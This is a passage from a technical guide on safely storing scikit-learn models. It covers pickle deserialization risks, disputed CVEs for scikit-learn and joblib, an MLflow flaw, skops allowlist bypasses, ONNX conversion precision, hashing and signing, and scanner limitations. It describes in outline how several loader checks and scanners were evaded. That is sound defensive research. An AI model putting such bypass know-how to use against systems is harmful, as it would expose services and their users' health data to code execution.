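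The CVE Program published its record of the MLflow flaw on 17 August, with a severity score of 9.3. Two days later, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. SecurityWeek reported that attackers were stealing credentials and other secrets. MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.15.0.

This flaw lets an attacker read data without running code. It does not involve pickle, but it matters for pickled models because the attacker might steal an access key for the storage bucket. That key could let them replace `diabetes.pkl` with a malicious file, and the web service would run their code the next time it started. A registry that holds pickles therefore needs a login and a restricted network address, even if nobody considers the models secret.

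### Whether the library is at fault

The official records of MLflow's pickle flaws are not marked as disputed, but two similar records, for scikit-learn and joblib, have been disputed from early on.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) reports that scikit-learn up to version 0.23.0 can run commands from an untrusted file if someone passes the file to `joblib.load` and an object's `__reduce__` method calls `os.system`. The record notes that third parties dispute it because the documentation already describes `joblib.load` as unsafe and its secure use as the user's responsibility.

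Security organisations disagree widely about how serious this is. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows a critical score of 9.8. Debian's *CVE-2020-13092*, from the operating system's developers, classes the same issue as "unimportant".

The joblib record came four years later. A user reported that one of joblib's internal functions for reading arrays calls `pickle.load`, so a malicious file could run commands. Someone proposed a patch that would turn off unpickling in that function unless the caller asked for it, as NumPy's own code for reading arrays does. A maintainer closed the report in the joblib discussion *an unsafe use of pickle*. The maintainer pointed out that an attacker who can get a victim to load a file can do the same thing more simply with plain pickle, and that blocking one function inside the process would therefore achieve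 nothing.

`joblib.load` is already unpickling the file when it reaches the array function, so a malicious file could make its hostile call before a patch to that function had any effect. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024), joblib's developers dispute the flaw reported in the function because joblib uses it only when caching trusted content.

The verdicts on this record are even further apart:

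- CISA gave it 7.5, a high score, on the assumption that an attacker can reach joblib over a network.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2024-34997* calls it a flaw of moderate impact, partly because no Red Hat product includes joblib directly. In the company's bug tracker, Sampaio (2024), in *CVE-2024-34997 python-joblib*, noted that the problem with pickle was well known and that joblib's developers planned no fix.
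- Debian's *CVE-2024-34997* lists joblib as vulnerable, with "negligible security impact".
- Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024) lists the joblib packages in its supported releases as not affected.
- Snyk (2024) first listed a vulnerability and later added that it had been "deemed not a vulnerability".

These organisations agree about what the code does but differ over whether to judge `joblib.load` by itself or to assume that some program will pass it an untrusted file. CISA's score fits a service that accepts files from outside, such as the teaching site with the upload form. Debian's assessment is more accurate for a service that loads only its developer's own model.

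The case against the maintainers' position is that a written warning protects only people who read it. Someone who copies `pickle.load` from a tutorial may never open the documentation, and even readers of the warning may be unable to tell whether a file on a public hub is trustworthy.

The MLflow flaws are a stronger example because the user may not know that a pickle is involved. The vulnerable lines in MLflow are calls to `pickle.load` and `cloudpickle.load`, the same kind of call that scikit-learn's defenders consider the user's responsibility. But an MLflow user asks for a model by name, and MLflow's code determines how to load a file that someone else uploaded. A program that fetches and unpickles other people's files is itself vulnerable, regardless of any warnings in pickle's documentation. By that standard, the fault in a small web service is usually in its code or file permissions,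 which scikit-learn's developers can't fix.

Many teams use a tool that checks their installed packages against CVE records, but the results can be misleading about this risk. The tool may flag scikit-learn 0.23.0 but not 1.9.0, because the CVE record stops at 0.23.0, the latest release when the record was published. The next release did not fix the problem, and Debian still lists 1.9.0 as vulnerable. The joblib record names only version 1.4.2, but Debian lists 1.5.3 as vulnerable too. Upgrading either library may stop the warning, but `joblib.load` will still run whatever code the file specifies.

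## Choosing a file format: pickle, skops or ONNX

A developer can avoid pickle's main risk by saving the model in another format. scikit-learn's documentation suggests answering four questions in order:

1. Does anyone need the Python object again, or only its predictions? If predictions are enough, ONNX may be the best choice, because it stores the model's calculation and discards the object.
2. Is the source of the model completely trustworthy? If there is any doubt, the documentation recommends skops, which gives the object back but checks the file first.
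3. Does loading speed matter, or should several processes share one copy of the model? If so, joblib is worth considering. Otherwise pickle will do.
4. Do pickle and joblib both fail to save the model? Then cloudpickle may work.

The diabetes form only shows predictions, so ONNX suits it, and the scikit-learn documentation also rates ONNX as the most secure option. A statistician who wants to inspect the fitted steps in Python, or continue training the model on new patients, needs the Python object. A developer can meet both needs by putting the ONNX file on the server and keeping the training script and data to rebuild the object.

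The questions don't cover how simple the model is. A logistic regression has so few parameters that the developer can save them in a text file instead of using a model format.

### How skops checks a file

Hugging Face introduced skops in 2022 as a library for sharing scikit-learn models, and version 0.3, released that November, added a way to save them without pickle. Its `dump` and `load` functions look much like pickle's, but a `.skops` file is a ZIP archive. Inside it, a file named `schema.json` describes the model as a tree of nodes, with the arrays in separate files next to it. Here is a shortened sketch of the description for a scaler fitted to the glucose column:

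```json
{
  "__module__": "sklearn.preprocessing._data",
  "__class__": "StandardScaler",
  "__loader__": "ObjectNode",
  "content": {
    "with_mean": {"__loader__": "JsonNode", "content": "true"},
    "mean_": {"__loader__": "NdArrayNode", "file": "1.npy"}
  }
}
```

Each node names a loader, the part of skops that rebuilds that kind of node. Most also name a class and its module. Pickle imports names as it reaches them, but skops first checks every type in the tree against a built-in allowlist. It builds the model only if every type is on that list or on a second list that the developer supplies.

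```python
import skops.io as sio

# on the training computer
sio.dump(pipeline, "diabetes.skops")
print(sio.get_untrusted_types(file="diabetes.skops"))   # should print []

# on the server
pipeline = sio.load("diabetes.skops")
```

`get_untrusted_types` returns the types in the file that are not on skops's built-in list of trusted types. According to the skops changelog, that list has included all scikit-learn estimators since version 0.4, so the diabetes pipeline should need no approval. If `load` raises an error about an untrusted type, the developer should find out who changed the file, because a scaler and a logistic regression should not cause one.

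Models from other libraries need the developer's approval. The skops guide gives the example of a classifier from XGBoost, a library for combining many decision trees. `get_untrusted_types` returns two XGBoost types and one internal scikit-learn function. The developer looks up each one and passes the acceptable names to `load` through its `trusted` argument.

It is tempting to automate this step:

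```python
unknown = sio.get_untrusted_types(file="model.skops")
pipeline = sio.load("model.skops", trusted=unknown)   # approves everything
```

This code approves everything listed in `unknown` unless a person reads the list between the two lines. An attacker who writes the file also controls that list. HiddenLayer's *Model Deserialization Leads to Code Execution* (2024) showed that a malicious file could run code when loaded this way, and that both loading examples in the documentation at the time would have allowed it. The attack also worked with `trusted=True`, a shortcut that skipped the check. skops removed the shortcut in version 0.10, released a month later.

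The scikit-learn page and the skops guide still pass the whole list in their examples. Both tell the reader to inspect it first, but anyone who copies only the code loses that instruction. It is safer to type the approved names into the program:

```python
pipeline = sio.load("model.skops", trusted=[
    "xgboost.core.Booster",
    "xgboost.sklearn.XGBClassifier",
])
```

If someone later replaces the model with a file that contains another unknown type, `load` will refuse it.

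skops also has practical limits. It loads more slowly than pickle and still needs the same scikit-learn version on both machines. The guide warns that a custom function in a `FunctionTransformer` will not work, which rules out `zeros_to_missing`. For the diabetes data, scikit-learn's own classes can do the same job:

```python
from sklearn.compose import ColumnTransformer

fill_gaps = ColumnTransformer(
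    [("median", SimpleImputer(missing_values=0, strategy="median"), slice(1, 6))],
    remainder="passthrough",
)
pipeline = make_pipeline(fill_gaps, StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression(C=1e6))
```

The imputer treats zeros in the five measured columns as gaps, and the other three columns pass through unchanged.

Converting a suspicious pickle to skops does not make it safe to use. The `skops convert` command has to load the pickle first, and loading it runs any malicious code it contains. Converting a downloaded pickle to ONNX carries the same risk.

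### Flaws in the skops checks

The protection depends on skops checking exactly what it later loads. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues read the source code of skops and of Keras, a neural network library, to see whether their safety features worked. They found three flaws in each library, and all six let a malicious file run code during loading.

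One skops flaw was in `MethodNode`, which fetches a method from an object by name. skops checked the module and class written in the node, but not the name of the method. It also didn't compare that module and class with the object it was really using. A file could start from a trusted scikit-learn estimator and follow its attributes to Python's built-in functions, some of which run code. The developer, meanwhile, might see only a harmless type, such as an integer, on the list for approval. Since version 0.12.0, the module and class must match the real object, and the method's name appears on the list too. OSV's *CVE-2025-54413* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives this one a severity of 8.7 out of 10. (It says the fix is in version "12.0.0", which is a slip for 0.12.0.)

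Another flaw was in `OperatorFuncNode`, which uses functions from Python's `operator` module. Most of them are ordinary operations such as addition, but one calls any function it receives. skops checked the full name in the file, including the module, but then ignored the module and took the function from `operator`. A developer could approve `sklearn.SGDRegressor.call`, which sounds like part of a scikit-learn model, and skops would run `operator.call`. Version 0.12.0 rejects any `OperatorFuncNode` that names a module other than `operator`. OSV's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) also scores this flaw at 8.7.

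The remaining flaw bypassed the checks. skops loads the model when it produces a model card, a page that documents the model. If the file was not a ZIP archive, skops silently used `joblib.load` instead. The file's extension made no difference, so an attacker could rename a malicious pickle to `model.skops`. Since version 0.13.0, skops uses joblib here only if the developer sets `allow_pickle`. OSV's *CVE-2025-54886* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 8.4. The diabetes service would not have been exposed, because it calls `sio.load` directly and never makes a model card.

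The fixes came quickly, in versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0, which piwheels, a package site for Raspberry Pi computers, dates to 25 July and 6 August 2025. OSV published the three records within two days of the matching release.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their exploit files to Hugging Face, with the site's permission. The site labelled the files for `MethodNode` and `OperatorFuncNode` "Safe". None of its four scanners supported the skops format, but two reported "no issue" instead of reporting that the format was unsupported. Two scanners did detect the renamed pickle.

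The team also asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would feel running short scripts that loaded someone else's model. For Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the script turned on the `safe_mode` option. The number of people worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8.

Some of that extra comfort is reasonable, because `safe_mode` blocks the easiest attack. But the researchers had already found three ways around it, and Google's security team told them they no longer considered it a security boundary. For a similar option in PyTorch, comfort rose less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The survey was small, recruited partly through social media, and included no questions about skops. It suggests that a reassuring name can make people less careful, but not how much skops users trust the phrase "secure persistence" in the title of their guide.

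### Later fixes in skops

skops has had more flaws since then. Version 0.15, released between April and September 2026, fixed a problem with saved random-number generators. skops took a function name from the file and called that function from NumPy's random-number module, while `get_untrusted_types` reported nothing. As with `OperatorFuncNode`, the check did not cover the name that skops used.

The same version fixed the `skops update` command, which converts old files to the current format but had been automatically approving every type in a file. HiddenLayer had criticised this behaviour two years earlier. A packaging mistake had left the `skops` command out of installations since version 0.11, which probably limited the danger.

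Version 0.15 also removed two decision-tree types from the built-in allowlist. They store the positions of branches in memory, and skops doesn't check those positions, so a damaged or malicious file could load normally and crash the service at the first prediction. A developer who uses a random forest now has to approve a type that every random forest contains, but approving it doesn't check whether the particular file is sound.

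The changelog gives no CVE numbers for these fixes, so a tool that compares installed packages with CVE records may not flag an older version. PyPI's *SKOPS* page dates version 0.16.0 to 24 September 2026. The changelog describes version 0.17, which, before building anything, rejects a file if any part has the wrong kind of content.

The skops guide now describes the loader as ready for production but advises loading files only from trusted sources. This is stricter than the second question in scikit-learn's guidance, which recommends skops to people who doubt a file's source. The stricter advice fits the record better. skops is a good second defence if someone tampers with a model the developer expected to be genuine, but it does not justify loading a stranger's file on a server with health data.

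### Storing the calculation with ONNX

An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file describes the model as a graph of predefined operations, such as scaling a row of numbers or computing their weighted sum. A separate program, the runtime, applies these operations to the input without rebuilding a Python object.

A library called skl2onnx translates a fitted pipeline into such a graph. It needs an example row to learn the number of columns and the type of number:

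```python
import numpy as np
from skl2onnx import to_onnx

example = table[:1].to_numpy(dtype=np.float32)
graph = to_onnx(pipeline, example)
with open("diabetes.onnx", "wb") as f:
    f.write(graph.SerializeToString())
```

The server then needs the runtime, but not scikit-learn:

```python
import numpy as np
from onnxruntime import InferenceSession

session = InferenceSession("diabetes.onnx", providers=["CPUExecutionProvider"])
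row = np.array([[6, 148, 72, 35, 0, 33.6, 0.627, 50]], dtype=np.float32)
answers, probabilities = session.run(None, {"X": row})
risk = probabilities[0][1]      # about 0.72
```

This server still needs Python because it uses Flask, but the runtime also works without Python, for example in a phone app or a hospital program written in another language. The runtime also usually needs much less memory for a small model.

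The limited set of operations also makes ONNX safer than pickle. A pickle can call any function on the computer, whereas an ONNX graph can normally use only the operations that the runtime provides. Digregorio and colleagues therefore consider arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely, although they did not search it for flaws as they did skops and Keras.

scikit-learn's documentation still recommends running ONNX models in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on what a program can use. The permitted operations are enough to express almost any computation. A malicious graph could ask for an enormous array, or repeat a calculation until the server stopped responding. A sandbox with limits on memory and time would contain the damage.

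ONNX's *Supported scikit-learn Models*, made for a development version of scikit-learn 1.5, lists 130 of 191 classes as supported for conversion. They include logistic regression, `StandardScaler`, `SimpleImputer` and random forests, but not the preparation steps `TargetEncoder` and `SplineTransformer`. The gaps matter less for a prediction service than the count suggests, because some of the missing classes are clustering methods that cannot classify a new case or base classes that nobody uses directly. `RandomizedSearchCV`, which tries out settings for a model, is also missing, but the developer can convert the best model it found.

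A class on the list may still fail to convert. `FunctionTransformer` is listed, but the converter can't translate arbitrary Python code inside it. A developer could write a custom converter for `zeros_to_missing`, but scikit-learn warns that the instructions for doing so are sparse. The `ColumnTransformer` version of the pipeline avoids the custom code.

ONNX removes the need to match scikit-learn versions, but it has its own version numbers. Operations can change between releases, and a number called the opset records which definitions a file uses. According to ONNX's converter documentation, the developer can request a lower opset with `target_opset`. This helps when the server's runtime is older than the converter.

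### Rounding at a decision-tree threshold

scikit-learn does most of its arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 significant digits. Converted models usually use 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven. For logistic regression this hardly matters, because a tiny change in the input causes a tiny change in the probability. The woman's 72% might differ in the seventh decimal place.

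A decision tree, by contrast, compares a value with a threshold at each split and goes left if the value is less than or equal to the threshold, and right otherwise. If rounding either number changes the result of that comparison, the prediction can jump to that of another branch.

*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* examines this case. scikit-learn rounds the input to 32 bits but keeps the threshold at 64 bits. ONNX requires both to have the same type, so the converter has to round the threshold too. For example, the threshold might be 0.99999999 and the input exactly 1. That threshold falls between two adjacent 32-bit numbers, 0.99999994 and 1.

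| Threshold used | Is 1 ≤ threshold? | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn's original, 0.99999999 | No | Right |
| Rounded to the nearest 32-bit number, 1 | Yes | Left |
| Rounded down, 0.99999994 | No | Right |

Rounding a decision tree's threshold to the nearest 32-bit number can send an input down the wrong branch. skl2onnx avoids this by rounding the threshold down whenever the nearest 32-bit number would be higher. No 32-bit input can fall between the original threshold and the rounded one, so every comparison gives the same answer. In a test on pairs of numbers very close to 1, ordinary rounding gave the wrong answer for 5.75% of the pairs, while skl2onnx's rule made no errors.

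A tree trained on the unscaled diabetes data would rarely have this problem. Glucose readings are whole numbers and scikit-learn puts thresholds halfway between two training values, so a 32-bit float can store a typical threshold, such as 127.5, exactly.

The converter's rule cannot help if the input changes before it reaches the tree. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* uses 10,000 made-up cases designed to make the conversion fail. It trains a `StandardScaler` followed by a decision tree on some of the cases and compares the original and converted models on the rest. Their predictions differed by as much as 191, and the largest relative error was more than four times the correct value.

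The scaler causes this because scikit-learn and the converted model calculate the scaled values with different precision, so a value close to a threshold can end up on the other side. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* also explains that the converted scaler multiplies by 1/*s* instead of dividing by the spread *s*, and rounding can make the two results differ in the last digit.

The tutorial solves the problem by making both versions scale in 64 bits with a true division and round to 32 bits just before the tree, which reduces the largest difference to 0.00002. An easier solution for most services is to leave the scaler out, because a tree compares one column at a time with a threshold and gains nothing from scaling.

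*Float32 vs Float64* reports fewer differences with scikit-learn 1.8 and later, where the number type stays more consistent. Running the training table through both versions of the model before release is still worthwhile. The developer should look at the largest difference, because an average over 768 women could hide one whose predicted risk jumped from 10% to 60%.

### Nine numbers in a text file

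The diabetes model is simple enough to need no special format. Predictions use only 25 of the pipeline's 33 learned numbers, because they don't use the scaler's variances. The developer can save those 25 as JSON.

Some algebra reduces them to nine. Let *x* be a measurement, *m* its mean, *s* its standard deviation and *w* its coefficient in the fitted pipeline, with *b* as the constant. The pipeline calculates the score

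z = b + Σ w(x − m)/s

which is the same as

z = (b − Σ wm/s) + Σ (w/s)x

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the visitor, so it becomes the new constant, and *w*/*s* becomes the new coefficient. For body mass index, the pipeline's coefficient is about 0.707 and the standard deviation about 7.88. Dividing one by the other gives 0.0897, the coefficient used to calculate the woman's score by hand at the start. The training script can do this for every column:

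```python
import json

scaler, model = pipeline[0], pipeline[-1]
weights = model.coef_[0] / scaler.scale_
constant = model.intercept_[0] - (weights * scaler.mean_).sum()

with open("diabetes.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump({
        "constant": float(constant),
        "weights": dict(zip(scaler.feature_names_in_, weights.tolist())),
    }, f, indent=2)
```

This code is for the original pipeline, with only a scaler and a logistic regression. The web program needs no machine-learning library:

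```python
import json
import math

with open("diabetes.json") as f:
    model = json.load(f)

def risk(values):
    z = model["constant"]
    for name, weight in model["weights"].items():
        z += weight * values[name]
    return 1 / (1 + math.exp(-z))
```

For the woman in the running example, `risk` returns 0.72. The function finds each measurement by name, so moving a box on the form can no longer swap her glucose and blood pressure. The file is also readable, so if someone lowers the constant by 3, the change appears as one edited line in the project's history, whereas a change to a pickle appears only as different bytes.

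skops uses JSON too, so the file type can't be what makes this safe. In a skops file, some of the text tells the program which classes and functions to use. In `diabetes.json`, the text only labels numbers, and the program does the same multiplication and addition whatever the labels are. Digregorio and colleagues draw the same distinction: a format carries more risk the more kinds of object it can describe, whether it uses JSON or pickle. Google's security team put it to them more bluntly: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

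However, the developer has to rewrite the preparation steps by hand and keep them up to date. If a later version of the pipeline fills gaps with medians, the web program must use the same medians, or its predictions will be wrong without any error message. Comparing the predictions of both versions on all 768 rows would reveal the mistake. If the versions match, their predictions should differ by far less than a millionth, since Python writes 64-bit numbers to JSON without losing digits.

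This method suits linear and logistic regression, and it is manageable for a single small tree. A forest of several hundred trees is too large to copy out by hand, so ONNX is the better choice there. For the diabetes form, the JSON file is the best option. Pickle would also require keeping the scikit-learn versions the same.

| Format | Can loading run an attacker's code? | What it can store | What the server needs |
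|---|---|---|---|
| pickle or joblib | Yes | Nearly all estimators; custom functions only by name | The same package versions as in training |
| cloudpickle | Yes | The same, plus the code of notebook functions | The same package versions and exactly the same Python |
| skops | Not if the checks work and the approved types are safe; several versions had flaws | Most scikit-learn estimators; some other libraries after approval | The same package versions, and a skops release that can read the file |
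| ONNX | Unlikely, but a graph can exhaust memory or processor time | 130 of 191 scikit-learn classes in ONNX's count | A runtime that supports the file's opset; no scikit-learn |
| Coefficients as JSON | No | Linear and logistic regression with simple preparation | A few lines of code that match the training steps |

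## Checking a model file before it is loaded

A team that stays with pickle has to check the model file before loading it, because malicious code in the file would run during loading. The team needs to check both that the file is the one it made and that it is harmless, since a colleague's genuine file can contain malicious code and a stranger's file can be safe. Hashes and signatures establish where a file came from, while allowlists and scanners look for harmful content.

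Checking where a model file came from is much easier than showing that it is harmless, and its origin matters in every format. If someone lowered the constant in `diabetes.json` by 3, the edit would not run any code, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would still reveal it.

### Hashes, HMACs and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash, normally written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If `diabetes.pkl` on the server has the hash that the training script printed, it is identical to the file the script hashed.

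If the hash is saved as `diabetes.pkl.sha256` in the same folder as the model, the comparison will catch a broken download but not an attack, because anyone who can write to the folder can replace both files. The hospital team with ten analysts writing to its bucket should keep the hash in the web program's code, where a colleague reviews every change. An analyst can still overwrite the model, but the service will not load the changed file.

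This requires a code change for every new model, which doesn't suit an automatic retraining job. The job could instead use Python's `hmac` module to sign the file with a secret key it shares with the server. This produces an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), which the job can store next to the model. The server checks the HMAC by recomputing it from the file and the key. But any server that can check an HMAC can also create one, so an attacker who breaks into one server can sign models that all the others will accept.

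A digital signature avoids this with two keys. The training job signs the file with a private key, and the servers check the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. Python's standard library does not support digital signatures, but the widely used `cryptography` package does.

| | What a match proves | Who could forge it | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are the bytes that someone hashed earlier | Anyone who can change the stored hash | Where an attacker cannot write, such as reviewed code |
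| HMAC | Someone with the secret key approved these bytes | Anyone with the key, including every server | Next to the model |
| Signature | Someone with the private key approved these bytes | Anyone with the private key | Next to the model |

Unlike a hash in the code, an HMAC or signature does not stop the service from accepting an old model. An attacker with access to the bucket could put back last year's model together with its genuine signature. To prevent this, the training job can sign the version number along with the file, and the server can reject any version other than the one it expects.

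### Loading the same bytes that passed the check

A program can compute the right hash and still load the wrong file. If it opens `diabetes.pkl` once to check it and again to load it, someone can replace the file in between. The flaw in MLflow's temporary folders gave other users of the machine a similar opportunity. The program should therefore read the file into memory once, verify those bytes and then load them:

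```python
import hashlib
import pickle
from pathlib import Path

EXPECTED = "..."    # the 64 characters printed by the training script

data = Path("diabetes.pkl").read_bytes()            # read once
if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != EXPECTED:    # verify
    raise RuntimeError("diabetes.pkl is not the released model")
pipeline = pickle.loads(data)                       # load the same bytes
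```

For an HMAC, only the check in the middle changes:

```python
tag = hmac.new(key, data, "sha256").hexdigest()
if not hmac.compare_digest(tag, stored_tag):
    raise RuntimeError("diabetes.pkl has no valid HMAC")
```

`compare_digest` takes the same time wherever the two values differ, so an attacker cannot time the replies to work out the correct HMAC piece by piece. The HMAC key should come from the server's protected settings, not from the bucket or the code.

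The same order works for joblib if the program passes `io.BytesIO(data)` to `joblib.load`, but this prevents memory mapping, which needs the arrays to stay in a file on disk. A team that needs memory mapping should copy the file to a folder that only an administrator can write to, and verify the copy there.

### OpenSSF's model signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) in June 2025 (OpenSSF, 2025). It gives a common method for signing both scikit-learn models, which are usually one file, and large neural networks, which may consist of dozens. Contributors came from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and HiddenLayer, among others.

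Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the signing tool hashes each file in the model, lists the hashes with their file paths, and then signs the list. According to OpenSSF's project page, this works for any model format, and the signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or the free signing service Sigstore.

With Sigstore, the team doesn't have to guard a private key for years. When the training job finishes, it proves its identity to Sigstore through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, where the company can watch for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. Somebody has to read the log for this to help, and because the log is public, it also reveals who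 signed. A hospital that wants to keep this private may prefer its own key pair.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer says that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, is adopting the standard too. Maruseac, who chairs OpenSSF's working group on AI, has announced a first stable release of the software, but the package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classes the October 2025 version as alpha, an early stage of development. A hash in the code is enough to check a single `diabetes.pkl` and needs no extra package. OMS makes more sense for a team that publishes models for others or runs many servers.

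Maruseac recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when a team selects it for deployment and when it becomes the input for another model. These checks don't examine what the model does, so a pipeline that an attacker altered before signing would pass them all. The same limit applies to software packages. PyPI's *Fickling*, the Python package index's page for a security tool, shows a SHA-256 hash and a verified publisher for each of the tool's files, but also warns that the index cannot guarantee any package's security.

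### An allowlist for the diabetes model

A developer can restrict which classes and functions a pickle imports while it loads. The unpickler looks up each one by calling a method named `find_class` with the module and the name, and a subclass of `pickle.Unpickler` can override this method to accept only certain names. Python's documentation includes an example that permits five harmless built-in types and rejects the "hello world" pickle with an error before any command runs.

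The diabetes pipeline should need eight names with current versions of scikit-learn and NumPy:

```python
import io
import pickle

ALLOWED = {
    ("sklearn.pipeline", "Pipeline"),
    ("sklearn.preprocessing._data", "StandardScaler"),
    ("sklearn.linear_model._logistic", "LogisticRegression"),
    ("numpy", "ndarray"),
    ("numpy", "dtype"),
    ("numpy._core.numeric", "_frombuffer"),
    ("numpy._core.multiarray", "_reconstruct"),
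    ("numpy._core.multiarray", "scalar"),
}

class ModelUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) in ALLOWED:
            return super().find_class(module, name)
        raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} is not allowed")

pipeline = ModelUnpickler(io.BytesIO(data)).load()
```

The last line replaces `pickle.loads(data)`, so the program still loads the bytes it has verified. To build the list for another model, the developer trains the model, runs `pickletools` on the new file and copies the names that the import opcodes use. As with skops, the list must not come from the suspicious file. If an upgrade moves a class to another module, loading will fail with an error that gives the missing name.

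It would be less work to permit everything whose module starts with `sklearn` or `numpy`. The trouble is that a big library contains far more than model classes. NumPy has functions that open files and functions that unpickle data, and libraries import Python's own modules for internal use, so a path that begins inside a trusted library can end at a function that runs commands. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) gives four conditions that an import must meet before it belongs on an allowlist:

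- It cannot run code, or cause code to run, in any form.
- It cannot read or set the attributes or items of other objects.
- It cannot import other Python objects or get hold of ones already in memory.
- It cannot start another round of unpickling, even indirectly.

Hardly any library meets these conditions as a whole, so the developer has to judge each name separately.

Some names are hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, give the example of Python's `getattr`, which fetches an attribute from an object. An attacker can misuse it, but a popular neural network library also writes it into harmless files of training settings. Blocking it stops those files from loading, but permitting it weakens the protection. They conclude that restricted unpicklers are an improvement but have serious limits. That is a fair judgement for a hub with millions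 of models, but the diabetes pipeline has no use for `getattr`, and its developer knows in advance everything the file should contain.

An allowlist doesn't check the model's coefficients, and a file that passes can still describe an array big enough to exhaust the server's memory. The allowlist also works only if the installed code behind each permitted name is genuine. It covers only the unpickler that uses it. `joblib.load` uses its own unpickler, and joblib's function for reading arrays can call `pickle.load` again, so a developer who wants this protection should save the model with plain pickle.

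### PickleBall: allowlists written by a program

Writing eight names by hand is easy, but someone who loads many kinds of model would need a list for each. This is common with neural networks, since nearly half of the popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files in March 2025. *PickleBall* describes a tool that derives each list from the source code of the library that made the model.

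The tool starts from the model's expected class and records the types of its attributes. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, the tool also records the function that the method returns. It repeats this for every class it discovers, producing a long list of names that a pickle may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. When a file imports a name outside the first list, the loader inserts a placeholder that raises an error only if the program tries to use it, so a harmless model with an odd leftover attribute can still work.

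The researchers tested their tool on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. The table compares the tool with two scanners and with PyTorch's built-in loader, which has one fixed allowlist.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
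|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 |
| ModelScan | Denylist, reads the file | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, watches the file load | 40 | 0 |

PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, though the loading rate varied widely by library. All 76 models from one text-processing library loaded, but only 15 of 51 from an image-recognition library did, partly because those files used inconsistent module names.

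Loading took 2.62% longer on average than with a version of pickle written in Python. `pickle.load` normally uses a faster version written in C, so the slowdown on a real server would be larger. `ModelUnpickler` still uses the C version.

None of the 16 libraries is scikit-learn, so the 79.8% figure is weak evidence about scikit-learn models. The tool also cannot find the attributes of classes written in C. Scikit-learn's decision trees are compiled classes, so a random forest would probably need manual work. Five of the 16 libraries needed small manual changes to their source code before the analysis would run.

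The handwritten list is also much stricter for one known model. The 76 text-processing models used five names in total, while the generated policy permitted 1,087 imports and 61 calls. *PickleBall* acknowledges that an attacker might combine permitted calls to cause harm, though its researchers knew of no such attack.

### How scanners read a file, and why they miss things

A scanner inspects a pickle without running it. It reads the opcodes in order, as `pickletools` does, and keeps track of the text that each one would push onto the stack. When it reaches an import opcode, it records the module and name instead of importing them. Most scanners then compare these names with a denylist. The picklescan project page on PyPI, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a warning about `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, in one demonstration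 model.

Fickling goes further by working through the whole file with its own imitation of the pickle machine, which records what each call would do, and writing out equivalent Python code for a person to read. *Never a dill moment* (Trail of Bits, 2021) shows that Fickling's safety check did not declare even a harmless list safe, and reported only that it had failed to detect anything overtly unsafe.

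That caution is justified because a denylist can't be complete. Many functions in Python and its libraries call a dangerous function internally. The list would have to include all of them, and each new library release can add more. Scanners also have to find the pickle. Joblib can compress a file in several ways and other libraries put pickles inside archives, so a scanner that doesn't unpack a file exactly as the library does may miss the opcodes.

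In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 22 routes by which five libraries, including NumPy and joblib, unpickle data when they load a model. All four scanners they tested missed 19 of the 22. They also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of them.

The researchers were searching for blind spots, so these figures don't measure the share of real malicious files that scanners miss. They reported the gaps to the developers, who may have closed some of them since. ModelScan's 9 misses among 84 files are closer to everyday conditions, but that figure probably understates how often scanners miss malicious files, since most of the 84 were collected only because earlier scans had found them.

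### SafePickle: a scanner that learns

Ohayon and colleagues tried to recognise malicious files without using lists of names. They trained a random forest on the share of a file's opcodes that each opcode makes up. They collected 727 files from Hugging Face, translated each into Python code and labelled 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious.

On the test files, the forest caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.92% of the harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which the forest missed two malicious files and flagged four harmless ones. With so few malicious files, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

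The paper's main comparison is also uneven. It uses the F1 score, which combines missed files and false alarms, and reports 90.01% for SafePickle against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. SafePickle's figure appears to average its scores for malicious and harmless files, while the scanners' figures cover malicious files only. On malicious files alone, SafePickle scores about 82%, which is still the highest.

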